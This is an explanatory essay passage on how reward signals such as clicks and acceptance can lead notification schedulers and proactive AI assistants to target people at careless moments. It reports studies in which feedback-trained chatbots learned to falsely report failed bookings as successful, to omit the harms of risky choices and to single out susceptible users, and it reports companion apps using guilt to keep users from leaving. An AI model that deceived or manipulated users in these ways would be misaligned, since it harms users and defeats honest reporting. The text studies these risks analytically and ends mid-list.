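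People also reported a specific goal in 65.6% of cases when asked at the start of an app use, but in only 51.4% when asked between 15 seconds and two minutes in. This suggests that people lose their sense of purpose as they use an app, which could connect the strongest feature of the 2017 study with habit, since someone who has just unlocked a phone is often already using it without a clear purpose. But the researchers asked about a different set of uses at each point. Someone who checked the weather and closed the app after five seconds could be counted only in the first group, so part of the fall may come from people with a specific goal leaving early rather than from people forgetting their goal.

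By a rough calculation, habit could account for most of the clicks a model learns from. Suppose a message gets 2.5 times as many clicks during habitual use as during purposeful use, which is about the ratio the BuzzFeed pilot found for boredom. Habitual use made up roughly 40% of app use in the study by Lukoff and colleagues. If messages were sent at random during phone use, about 62% of their clicks would then come from people acting habitually, and the model would be trained to treat those clicks as successes.

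If habitual use were again 0.68 points less meaningful, the average rating when people click would be about 0.15 points below the average for all use. That is a small drop, but a small average drop can include a few purchases that someone badly regrets. The calculation also treats boredom and habit as the same thing, though nobody has shown that they are.

People can also rate their phone use as low in meaning without regretting it. Some of the people Lukoff's team interviewed valued what the researchers call "micro escapes". A man who worked in customer service turned to his phone to calm down after customers had cursed at him, and a father of three used games to relax when the kitchen got hectic. Both might call what they did meaningless and still endorse having done it. People were less positive about escaping boredom or tiredness. One said she still went on Facebook when she was stuck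 on her writing, even though it never made her feel better.

Many smartphone users deal with notifications in the middle of other tasks, not only when they are idle. Chang et al. (2023) used diaries and interviews to study why 34 people did this. Someone who interrupts their work to read a message may be avoiding the work or may have decided that the message matters more.

### Tiredness and late hours

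The worry about 11 p.m. draws on ego depletion, a popular theory that self-control uses up a limited supply. A day full of decisions would leave little for the evening. In *Ego Depletion* (1998), Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues seated hungry students in front of radishes and freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Those who had to eat radishes and leave the biscuits alone later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 minutes for those who had eaten the chocolate.

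In *Spent Resources*, Vohs and Faber (2007) applied the theory to shopping. In their experiments, people who had just done a task that demanded self-control felt stronger urges to buy and spent more when unexpectedly given a chance to shop. If that held generally, a company could profit from waiting until its users were worn out.

Larger tests have not confirmed the basic effect. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues had 23 laboratories run the same experiment with 2,141 people in total. Those who had first done the demanding task performed 0.04 standard deviations worse. With one person picked at random from each group, the one who had done the demanding task would do worse about 51% of the time. Vohs herself then led a test with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, published in 2021, which found an effect of 0.06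 standard deviations. These results cast doubt on the shopping experiments, which rely on the same mechanism.

But the replications tired people for only a few minutes, so they do not show that people choose as well after a bad night or a 14-hour day as they do when rested. Severe sleep loss does seem to affect choices. Killgore, Balkin and Wesensten (2006), in *Impaired Decision Making Following 49 h of Sleep Deprivation*, had 34 volunteers play a card game in which some decks offer large wins but lose money over time. The volunteers learned to avoid those decks when rested, but after more than two days without sleep they chose them more often as the game went on. The experiment is a poor guide to an ordinary evening, because a user who got up at 7 a.m. and reads a message at 11 p.m. has been awake for only 16 hours.

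Online chess is closer to everyday conditions, and a computer can score every move while the server records how long it took. In *Time to Decide*, Leone, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2017) found that players moved faster and less accurately later in the day than in the morning. This is fairly direct evidence that people deliberate less as the day goes on. Yet the players' overall performance did not change with the time of day, because chess players can use the time they save on one move for another. Someone who buys a coat too quickly doesn't get that benefit, but can often return the coat.

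Evidence from phones is weaker still. *From Screen Time to Daily Rhythms*, a study of 1,797 German adults, found that longer phone sessions cluster in the morning as well as the evening. Pielot and colleagues cite research that found people use entertainment apps more when they are less alert. Four of the 11 people Lukoff and colleagues interviewed said they turned to their phones as an escape more often as they got tired at night. But all 45 participants, on average, rated use between midnight and 6 a.m. only 0.17 points less meaningful than morning use, and evening use 0.06 points less. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both were far smaller than the 0.68-point difference for habit.

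Time of day is therefore a poor indicator of how carefully people choose. A rule that kept assistants silent after 10 p.m. would protect people's sleep, but it would miss someone scrolling absent-mindedly at 3 p.m. and block messages to someone who thinks best at night. None of these studies measured whether people buy more impulsively late in the evening or are more likely to regret those purchases.

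### Choices that nobody measured

None of the studies of phone use described here measured how carefully people thought at the moments a model picked. The BuzzFeed pilot came closest, because a model chose many of the moments and the researchers counted the clicks, but they did not ask people the next day whether they were glad to have read the article. Lukoff and colleagues did ask people to judge their app use in general, but not their responses to messages sent at chosen moments.

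Researchers have therefore measured the two halves of the argument on different people. Phone use predicts clicks, boredom and habit to some extent, and people find habitual use less meaningful. The claim that a model's clicks come disproportionately from careless choices is an inference from these results. It is plausible for light entertainment, where the boredom pilot and the ratings of meaning both suggest it. There is almost no evidence for purchases or for the practical suggestions that assistants mostly make. Finding out would take an experiment that sends the same message at moments the model picks and at random moments, then later asks people whether they stand by what they did.

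## What does a scheduling system learn when it is rewarded for clicks?

A model that predicts clicks does not send anything by itself. A company also needs a rule that turns each prediction into a decision, and the simplest is a threshold, written here as θ:

send now if P(click | send now) > θ

The left side is the estimated chance that the person will click if the message arrives now. Suppose a model estimates a 4% chance for the coat message at 10 a.m. and 6% at 11 p.m. If θ is 5%, the system holds the message until 11 p.m. With a higher θ, the system sends fewer messages, and people click a larger share of them.

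Yamamoto, Sato and colleagues note in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Push Notification Strategies on Streaming Platform Engagement* that many apps still use the same timing for everyone or run simple tests. Others rely on predictions. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Timing of Reminders for Unopened Apps*, describe scheduling reminders for when the user is "most likely to open the app". Uber (2022) scores each pairing of a message and a time for its food-delivery service by the predicted chance of an order within 24 hours. An order takes more commitment than a click, but it counts the same whether or not the customer is later glad they ordered.

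### Waiting for a break

Yahoo! JAPAN's scheduler used a rule of this kind to find natural breaks in people's activities. It halved the average response time without a significant rise in clicks. In *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild*, Tsubouchi and Okoshi (2017) examined what the scheduler had learned. Its model added up the weights of 387 features, including the hour, the ringer volume and changes in physical activity. The researchers first trained it on data from 39 phones, then retrained it every night on logs from the users in the test. They labelled a detected break as "true" if the user clicked the notification within ten seconds.

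Most of the weights settled within about three days. Those that rose most included the weights for turning up the volume and for tilting a phone that had been lying still, as happens when someone picks it up. Weights fell for moments when nothing changed. The model had mostly learned to detect when people were reaching for their phones, which isn't a sign of carelessness.

But the ten-second label favours quick responses. If someone thinks about a notification for a minute before tapping, the tap does not count as a success. That hardly matters for a news article, since a hasty tap wastes only a little time. An assistant trained with the same label on shopping suggestions would learn to send them when people tap without pausing.

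In *Real-World Product Deployment of Adaptive Push Notification Scheduling on Smartphones*, Okoshi, Tsubouchi and Tokuda (2019) tested a redesigned version on 382,518 users for 28 days and found that the click rate rose by up to 60.7%, ten times the gain from the earlier system. Yahoo! JAPAN then switched it on for all users of its Android app, more than ten million people. The 60.7% increase is the largest they found, not the average, but it suggests that better timing can lead people to click more often as well as sooner.

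### Visits that would have happened anyway

A threshold on predicted responses rewards a message for things the person was about to do without it. LinkedIn avoided this with a rule for messages that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications*, give the rule as:

send now if [P(visit | send) − P(visit | don't send)] ÷ P(visit | don't send) > τ

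The part in square brackets is how much the message raises the chance of a visit within the next few hours. Dividing by the chance of a visit without the message adjusts for how active the user already is. Comparing the result at different times gives a rough estimate of the timing effect.

This can change which moment the system chooses. Suppose the user in the coat example often browses the shop in the evening. At 11 p.m., the chance of a visit is 25% without a message and 30% with one, a relative gain of 0.2. At 10 a.m., the chance is 5% without a message and 9% with one, a relative gain of 0.8. If τ is 0.5, the rule sends the message at 10 a.m., although a visit is much more likely at 11 p.m.

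If τ were zero, the system would send a message whenever it expected any gain. Yuan and colleagues say this would almost surely annoy users and reduce their visits in the long run. With a higher τ, the system holds messages back in case a better moment comes. LinkedIn chose τ by testing several values in live experiments.

Leaving out visits that would have happened anyway makes the estimate more accurate, but not necessarily safer for the user. Some of the remaining visits come from useful reminders and others from impulses that the user would not have had without the message, and the formula counts both equally.

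*Not So Timely* (2025) found that push notifications sent the instant someone turned on the screen, which companies often assume is the best moment, reduced people's daily use of the app. Messages that arrived one or two minutes later led to significantly more engagement, perhaps because they felt less intrusive. The study used data from a large push-notification platform in China to compare messages sent just inside and just outside the periods when the system was watching for the screen to turn on.

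### Learning from trial and error

A bandit algorithm tries several options and gradually shifts towards the ones that pay off, like a gambler working out which slot machine is the most generous. In its simplest form, it keeps an average for each option:

estimated value of an option = total reward from that option ÷ number of times tried

The system usually picks the option with the highest average reward and sometimes tries another in case the early results were misleading. When the reward is a click and the options are 10 a.m. and 11 p.m., it will settle on 11 p.m. if people click more then.

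In 2020, the language-learning app Duolingo described a bandit algorithm that chooses which practice reminder to send, but not when to send it. The algorithm is rewarded when the learner completes a lesson, and the data Duolingo released record whether this happened within two hours. Duolingo first analysed about 200 million reminders and found that learners with long streaks often did a lesson whatever the reminder said, which made reminders written for them look more effective than they were. It corrected for this by comparing each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. A study of timing similarly has to separate differences in how often people click from differences in when they click.

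Reminders also wear out with repetition. In a "recovering" bandit, which *Recovering Bandits* (2019) analyses, the expected reward from an option depends on how long ago the algorithm last used it. Duolingo lowers the score of a recently seen reminder and lets it recover along the same forgetting curve that the app uses for vocabulary. A simple formula for this is:

current score = usual score − penalty × (1/2)^(days since last seen ÷ half-life)

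With a half-life of ten days, a quarter of the penalty remains after twenty days. Duolingo reports that within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the bandit was especially good at bringing new learners back. People install the app to learn a language, so most would probably be glad to have completed a lesson. But the algorithm would work just as well with a reward that users care about less.

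Newer systems choose the time as well. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports an 11-month randomised trial on 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app. Software agents chose the wording, time and channel of each message, such as a push notification or an email. They used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each option based on the data so far and picks the option with the highest draw, so options with little data are still sometimes tried. The reward combined several events, including app opens and orders.

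During the first four months, while marketers were supplying new material, people opened the app from a notification on 65.3% more days than with the company's usual messages, but they placed orders on only 0.3% more days. In the next seven months, when the agents worked alone, the gains were 57% and 0.2%, and the gain in orders was too small to distinguish from zero.

Some people may have tapped a notification when they would otherwise have opened the app themselves, and the trial cannot separate the effect of timing from that of wording or channel. The researchers also did not ask users whether they regretted anything. Still, the agents would have looked far more successful to a company that looked only at taps than to one that looked at orders.

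### Counting what happens later

An irritating message may get a click today and lead the person to ignore messages next week. Reinforcement learning takes this into account by adding up rewards over time:

return = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose each step is a day, and a message brings one visit today but prevents one visit in a week and another in two weeks. If γ is 0.9, the return is 1 − 0.48 − 0.23 = 0.29, so the system sends the message. If γ is 0.98, the return is 1 − 0.87 − 0.75 = −0.62, so it doesn't.

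One common method, Q-learning, estimates the return from sending and from waiting in each situation and picks the higher:

Q(situation, action) = reward now + γ × best Q in the next situation

LinkedIn trained its system "offline", on records of past decisions, because a half-trained system experimenting on real users could flood them with messages. Yuan and colleagues rewarded the system for visits. In *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues also rewarded it for clicks and penalized it for each notification, because a system with a single positive reward would do badly at staying within limits such as those on message volume.

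*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version. It learns from past records which decisions tended to come before high rewards, and LinkedIn can then specify a level of reward and get decisions that go with it. At Douyin, Zhang and colleagues built a system that decides whether to send a message and when to consider the next one.

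| System | Rewarded for | Penalised for | Result compared with an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, messages that can wait (Yuan and colleagues) | Visits | Nothing | More engagement |
| LinkedIn, notifications in near real time (Prabhakar and colleagues) | Clicks and visits | Number of notifications | Better results in a live test |
| LinkedIn, newer version (Ocejo and colleagues) | Predicted clicks and actual visits | Number of notifications | Visits up 0.72%, notifications down 1.68%, no significant change in click rate |
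| Douyin (Zhang and colleagues) | The user being active that day | The user switching off notifications | Active days up 0.28%, users switching off notifications down 1.9% |

Twitter used reinforcement learning for the same purpose, and *Is now a good time?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues) reports that it improved user retention.

None of these systems maximises clicks alone, and the newest ones at LinkedIn and Douyin increased use while sending fewer notifications or causing fewer people to switch them off. This is evidence that optimising for engagement doesn't always mean pestering people. But none of the rewards in the table includes whether users were glad they had responded. Ocejo and colleagues treat the click rate as a sign of a notification's relevance and quality. They also found that LinkedIn could raise the rate in live tests just by setting a higher target for the model's reward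 from clicks.

The Douyin system learned a pattern that resembles the coat example. As the day went on, it became more likely to message heavy users who had not yet opened the app, with a peak in the evening, and less likely to message people who rarely used it. Zhang and colleagues explain that an evening message to a heavy user who has stayed away adds a lot to the expected reward, whereas a light user who is still inactive by then will probably not respond. Their explanation does not involve tiredness. But a heavy user may have stayed away because of a busy day or because they decided to use Douyin less. The reward is the same in either case, so the system is not trained to leave the second person alone.

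### When more engagement means less benefit

Treating clicks as a measure of what people want relies on the economic idea of revealed preference, that people's choices show what is good for them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled mathematically what happens when that idea is wrong. They compare a platform to a party host who sees guests finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guests may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

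In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as the user's real ones. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically moves on to the next. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side still wants more.
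- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The user gains v − W from each item until the reflective side has had enough, which takes 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average. The impulsive side then keeps the user there for another p ÷ (1 − p) items, each of which costs W. This gives:

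benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side stays away from the platform. For example, suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its content more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 6 |
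| 0.9 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. It could also average nine items per session with content that held the reflective side's interest for longer. With p at 0, the benefit would then be 18 instead of 6 for the same average session length.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. They also proved that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. In intermediate cases, moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so engagement and benefit can rise together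 up to a point and then diverge.

The model assumes that the platform wants only to benefit its users, so the harm comes from misreading their behaviour. But it is a theory about content within a session and uses no data on real users. Applying it to timing also requires assuming that the same message can appeal more to the impulsive side at some moments than at others. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit at all, so the expected benefit never falls below zero. Notifications could weaken this protection, because someone who taps one on impulse may begin a visit without that decision.

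### Two moments compared

The numbers in this example are invented to show how rewarding clicks could lead a scheduling system to choose the worse moment. A company sends the same 1,000 messages twice, once when people are reflective and once when they are thinking less carefully. It later asks everyone who clicked whether they still approve of what they did.

| | Reflective moment | Low-deliberation moment |
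|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 90 |
| Share endorsed later | 80% | 40% |
| Endorsed clicks | 40 | 36 |
| Regretted clicks | 10 | 54 |
| Endorsed minus regretted | 30 | −18 |

A system rewarded for clicks chooses the low-deliberation moment, which gets 90 clicks, over the reflective moment, which gets 50. If it were rewarded for endorsed clicks minus regretted ones, it would choose the reflective moment, which scores 30 to the other's −18. It would do so however heavily the company weighed regret, because the reflective moment has both more endorsed clicks and fewer regretted ones.

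If e is the share of clicks that people endorse, the difference between endorsed and regretted clicks is:

net clicks = clicks × (2e − 1)

The low-deliberation moment matches the reflective one when 90 × (2e − 1) = 30, which means people endorse two thirds of their clicks there (e = 2/3). Above that threshold, both rewards are higher at the low-deliberation moment, even though people still endorse a smaller share of their clicks there than at the reflective one. The threshold rises to 74% if a regretted click does twice as much harm as an endorsed click does good.

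The model doesn't need to be good at recognising low-deliberation moments. If it sent half of 1,000 messages at those moments and half at other times, it would get 70 clicks, of which users would endorse 38 and regret 32. If it learned to send 70% at low-deliberation moments, the company would see clicks rise 11% to 78, but net clicks (endorsed minus regretted) would fall from 6 to about −4.

### What has to go wrong

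This kind of harm requires three conditions. First, people must click more when they are deliberating less, and the model must be able to recognise those moments at least roughly. Second, endorsement must fall enough at those moments to outweigh the extra clicks. Third, the reward must not reflect that fall strongly enough to change the model's choice.

A penalty for driving people to switch off notifications captures some of this regret, but perhaps too little. During training, Zhang and colleagues weighted the penalty by a random number between 0 and 1, so that Douyin could adjust the balance later. At the top of that range, one person switching off notifications cancels out one active user. If the same weight applied to clicks in the example, the system would still choose the low-deliberation moment unless it made at least 40 more people switch off notifications. Many people who regret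 a click would probably just close the app and leave notifications on.

This result can arise without any designer wanting it or knowing about it. An engineer may reward clicks because they are plentiful and arrive within seconds, whereas regret may take a week and leave no trace in the log. The algorithm then gives more weight to whatever comes before a click. It doesn't need a feature labelled "tired" or "acting on impulse", because a late hour and a fifth phone unlock in ten minutes could indicate the same thing. The engineer would see a higher click rate and might reasonably conclude that the messages had become more relevant.

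The harm occurs only if all three conditions hold. If people click less when tired, a click reward will steer messages away from those moments. The evidence that people click more when they are thinking less carefully is indirect, and it is strongest for light entertainment. A model that has mainly learned which people click, rather than when each person clicks, won't steer messages towards anyone's weak moments, and the system can't hold urgent messages until such a moment arrives.

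People can endorse a click even if they made it carelessly. Someone who taps a late-night reminder without much thought and cancels an unused subscription will probably be glad the next morning. If an assistant sent only messages like that, training it on clicks could make it more useful, even when its users were barely paying attention.

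## What changes when the sender is an AI assistant?

A notification scheduler picks a time for a message that someone else wrote, and its role usually ends when the user taps the message or swipes it away. An assistant such as Muse or a dot also writes the message, draws on past conversations, mail and calendars, presents itself as a helper, answers replies and may be able to pay for what it suggests. Whether each of these abilities makes users more likely to do things they regret must mostly be inferred from how assistants work.

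### What an assistant can do that a scheduler can't

Letting an assistant write the message raises the risk of manipulation if the assistant is rewarded for clicks. A scheduler with ten possible times for one coat message has ten options. An assistant that can also word the message in 20 ways has 200, and the best of these will usually get more clicks than the best of the ten. At 10 a.m. it might list the price, the material and the return policy, and at 11 p.m. it might mention only that two coats are left in the user's size. In the delivery-app trial described earlier, software agents already combined wording with timing, but marketers supplied the material. Choosing the wording can also help the user, for example if the assistant adds that the discount lasts until Sunday and there is no need to decide at night.

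An assistant's memory and access to mail can raise or lower the risk of manipulation. A phone log may show that someone has unlocked their phone five times in ten minutes, but an assistant may know that they are saving for a deposit on a flat and returned the last three things they ordered at night. If training rewards progress towards the deposit, the assistant can decide not to suggest a coat, or mention the savings target next to its price. If training rewards clicks, the same knowledge could help it time the suggestion for the evening after a bad day at work, when the user wants cheering up. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu et al., 2026) sorts people's preferences about assistants into five categories, including when to make contact and how much control the user keeps. One of its examples is "Always ask before purchases over $50". An assistant that remembers this instruction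 is safer for that user than a shop's scheduler, which can't receive it.

The risk of manipulation is probably higher when the sender presents itself as a helper. People know that a shop's notification is meant to sell them something. According to the persuasion knowledge model, a marketing theory used in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), people become sceptical when they notice such a motive. They have less reason to look for one in a message from an assistant that found a lost booking for them that morning, even if its maker earns a commission on sales. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some users would also trust an assistant enough to accept its proposals without checking them.

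Continuing the exchange can put pressure on the user or help them decide. When a user replies "maybe later", an assistant can answer that stock is running low, and each further reply may reveal more about the user's mood. But the user can also ask whether the coat is warm enough or whether they can afford it, and may decide more carefully than they would from a notification. Rewarding assistants for further messages or completed sales favours those that overcome the user's hesitation.

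An assistant that can pay for the user raises the risk of manipulation because the user has fewer chances to stop. If buying a coat in a shop's app takes five steps, and a fifth of the remaining people give up at each one, about 33% of those who start will finish. If the assistant reduces this to a single approval, and a fifth give up there, 80% will finish. Some of the extra buyers wanted the coat but disliked filling in forms, while others would have changed their minds along the way. The purchase also takes seconds instead of minutes, so second thoughts are more likely to come after payment. The assistant can undo part of this harm by making returns equally easy.

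### How research assistants learn when to speak

Several of these abilities can help or harm depending on what training rewards. Developers define a good moment to speak by choosing a label, which is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. A need label marks moments when a person wanted help, whether or not an assistant offered any. An acceptance label marks moments when someone agreed to an offer, and a click label marks moments when someone tapped.

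*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) labels events by whether the user needed help. The researchers' software took a screenshot every second on the computers of volunteers, mostly students, and recorded 28,528 events during more than 500 hours of use. In about a quarter of the events, the volunteers were using an AI tool such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT. They had turned to the tool on their own, so the researchers counted these events as moments when the volunteers needed help. In the test, a model receives the previous five minutes of activity and predicts whether such a moment has come.

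DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of six models without special training, was right 64.4% of the time about whether a user needed help at a given moment, compared with about half the time for guessing. Training on 741 real examples raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while training on the same number of examples generated by a language model raised it only to 62.1%. Based on the reported scores, the version trained on real data found about 95% of the moments of need but would also have spoken at about 47% of the others. Tang and colleagues chose those other moments to resemble real requests, so false alarms might be rarer in everyday use.

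Giving models a structured record of each user's habits also raised overall accuracy from 53.7% to 60.1%. This suggests that knowing a user can help an assistant speak up when the user wants help, not only when the user is likely to say yes.

The main advantage of this need label is that the volunteers sought help before any proactive assistant wrote to them, so a model can't improve its score by catching people when they find it hard to refuse. The label is still flawed, because people may open a chatbot from habit or to avoid thinking, and the log misses needs they never took to one. Once an assistant is in use, its messages may also lead people to ask for help more often, and a developer who retrained it on the new logs would lose some of the label's main advantage.

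Acceptance labels don't have this advantage, because the assistant's offer influences the user's answer. Nathani and colleagues built a simulated phone on which one AI model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The simulated user has to move from screen to screen as a person would, while the assistant can read every app. When the assistant proposes a task, the user can accept, refuse or first look for more information. The researchers measured how often the user accepted and whether the task succeeded.

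Across 143 scenarios, the simulated user accepted 78.2% of proposals from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which completed the task in 42.0% of runs. The user accepted 63.7% of proposals from a small Qwen model, which completed the task in 18.5% of runs. Acceptance is measured per proposal and completion per run, but the results show that a model can often get the user to agree and still fail to do what the user needs.

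Nathani and colleagues suggest using both acceptance and task success as rewards in training. Rewarding success would correct some of the weakness of rewarding acceptance, but the researchers specify the goal in advance in their simulation, and nobody does that for a real user. They also acknowledge that their simulated users may not reproduce fatigue or emotional states. A developer who tested an assistant only on such users might never find out that tired people agree to its suggestions more often.

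Xuan and colleagues used people's acceptance of an assistant's suggestions in two stages. First, they used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,000 people with different ages, jobs and routines. These simulated users judged an assistant's proposals over a simulated week and explained what they would have preferred, which produced about 100,000 training examples for a small Llama model. In the second stage, the model adapts to each user based on whether they accept, reject or ignore its suggestions and how they rate things like timing and control.

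The researchers measured how often the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's judgement. The first stage raised this share from 14% to 82%, and individual adaptation raised it to about 88%. But the share was only 55% when Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and 40% when Llama 3.1 did, so the model had partly learned the preferences of GPT-4.1, which played the original users. In a study with 34 people, participants preferred the personalised response in 62% of comparisons, although they were judging illustrated stories rather than messages that interrupted their own day. Ratings of timing and control are more informative than a simple yes, but people gave them right after each suggestion, too early to capture much later regret.

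Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, found that an assistant may not need a language model to time its proposals. They trained a small network on a graph that links each event to the files, apps and searches involved. Their training label counts a moment as good if an assistant in an earlier dataset proposed a task then, or if the dataset records that the user accepted one. The network is therefore trained partly to imitate that assistant and partly to predict user acceptance.

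The network reached an AUC of 0.738 at identifying moments that called for a suggestion, compared with 0.668 for the best language model, and took about 11 milliseconds per event instead of 40. Its timing was a modest part of the benefit, raising the average quality score of the final suggestions by 3.2 points out of 100 compared with making a suggestion at every event. Choosing relevant files and topics instead of random ones raised the score by 8.6 points.

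A separate network for timing could also weaken safety training. A developer might train the language model to be honest and considerate but leave timing to a small network trained only on people's responses. The language model could then write an accurate message about the coat but have no influence over whether the user receives it at a weak moment.

None of these four projects trained on clicks alone. But acceptance has the same main weakness as clicks, because a user who says yes out of tiredness can leave the same record as one who has thought it over. Coco combined acceptance with signs of need, such as the user getting stuck, so some of its information doesn't depend on how persuasive its suggestions are.

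### When feedback teaches a model whom to mislead

The closest evidence that feedback can teach an assistant to exploit people is about what a model writes, not when it writes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In each round, the users gave a thumbs-up to answers they especially liked and a thumbs-down to answers they especially disliked. Training made the liked answers more likely and the disliked ones less likely, and the updated chatbot produced the next round's conversations.

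Most of the experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The researchers tested it in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and rewarded the good news. It also left out the drawbacks of harmful actions that users were considering and agreed with even extreme political views.

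At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. For the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only 2% of users approve when the chatbot encouraged something harmful, such as drug use. The chatbot could read a short background description of the user, which might suggest that the person depended on it or made their own decisions. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and give the others appropriate advice.

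A simplified example shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve only of sound advice and 20 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can give each the response it approves of and get all 1,000.

A model could also learn to behave differently on the few evenings when a user is exhausted, if the user welcomes hasty suggestions only then and their messages show the exhaustion. Williams and colleagues did not test this. Their simulated users had fixed traits and always started the conversation, so the chatbot never chose when to write.

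Two remedies worked only partly. Adding general safety examples did little in the conversations about personal problems, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but it also made some of the manipulation subtler. For example, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not detect the changes, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, scores on those tests were no worse than before training.

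These users were simulated, but Williams and colleagues argue that the danger remains even if only a small minority of real people give this kind of feedback. They also cite experiments by Wen and others in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being too agreeable showed a milder form of the problem in a real product. The training results don't seem limited to one small model, since harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

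In a later study, Xuan and colleagues followed their assistant through 500 interactions with each simulated user and saw no clear drift towards more aggressive behaviour. This result is more reassuring than the earlier experiments, but the researchers did not report testing users who reward an assistant for misleading them, the situation that caused problems in those experiments.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

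Some commercial chatbots already put pressure on people who try to leave. Companion apps offer an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in long ones, so an app can often detect when someone intends to stop.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user in six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as guilt, a hint of something interesting to come or a refusal to let the user go. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, used none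 of these tactics.

The audit does not show why the apps replied this way. Training on engagement or a company's instructions could explain it, or a model playing a needy character might be imitating needy characters in fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion replied with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the real apps, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies, or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

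| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time (seconds) | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

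The reply that promised one more thing kept people talking longest. They rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but it didn't make them significantly more likely to say they would quit. Part of its success is unsurprising because, unlike a neutral farewell, it invites a question. In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 Americans, people who received this reply were more curious about what the companion would say than those who received a neutral farewell, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more.

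People who kept writing often still wanted to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to one of the tactics. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were going. Many stayed briefly out of politeness. A system rewarded for further messages would count these replies as successes.

If people do what they said they would, a penalty for losing users would discourage the neediest replies but not the most effective one. However, people's stated intentions are weak evidence here because they gave them after reading a single exchange with a fictional company's app. Companion apps also sell a relationship, so their users may react differently from someone who receives a message about a coat.

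The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues measure the effect of the wording, not of the timing, because every reply came immediately after a goodbye. They still describe the tactics as strategically timed. The closest they came to testing timing was to vary the length of the conversation beforehand, and the promise of one more thing worked about equally well after five minutes and after fifteen.

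## When does choosing the moment count as manipulation?

Anyone can judge a companion app's clingy goodbye by reading it. A badly chosen moment leaves no trace in the text, so any manipulation must lie in why the sender chose that moment or in what the moment does to the recipient. Philosophers disagree about how much each of these matters. Four messages from an assistant help to show where they part ways:

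- The flight alert: an airline delays a flight, and the assistant tells the passenger at once.
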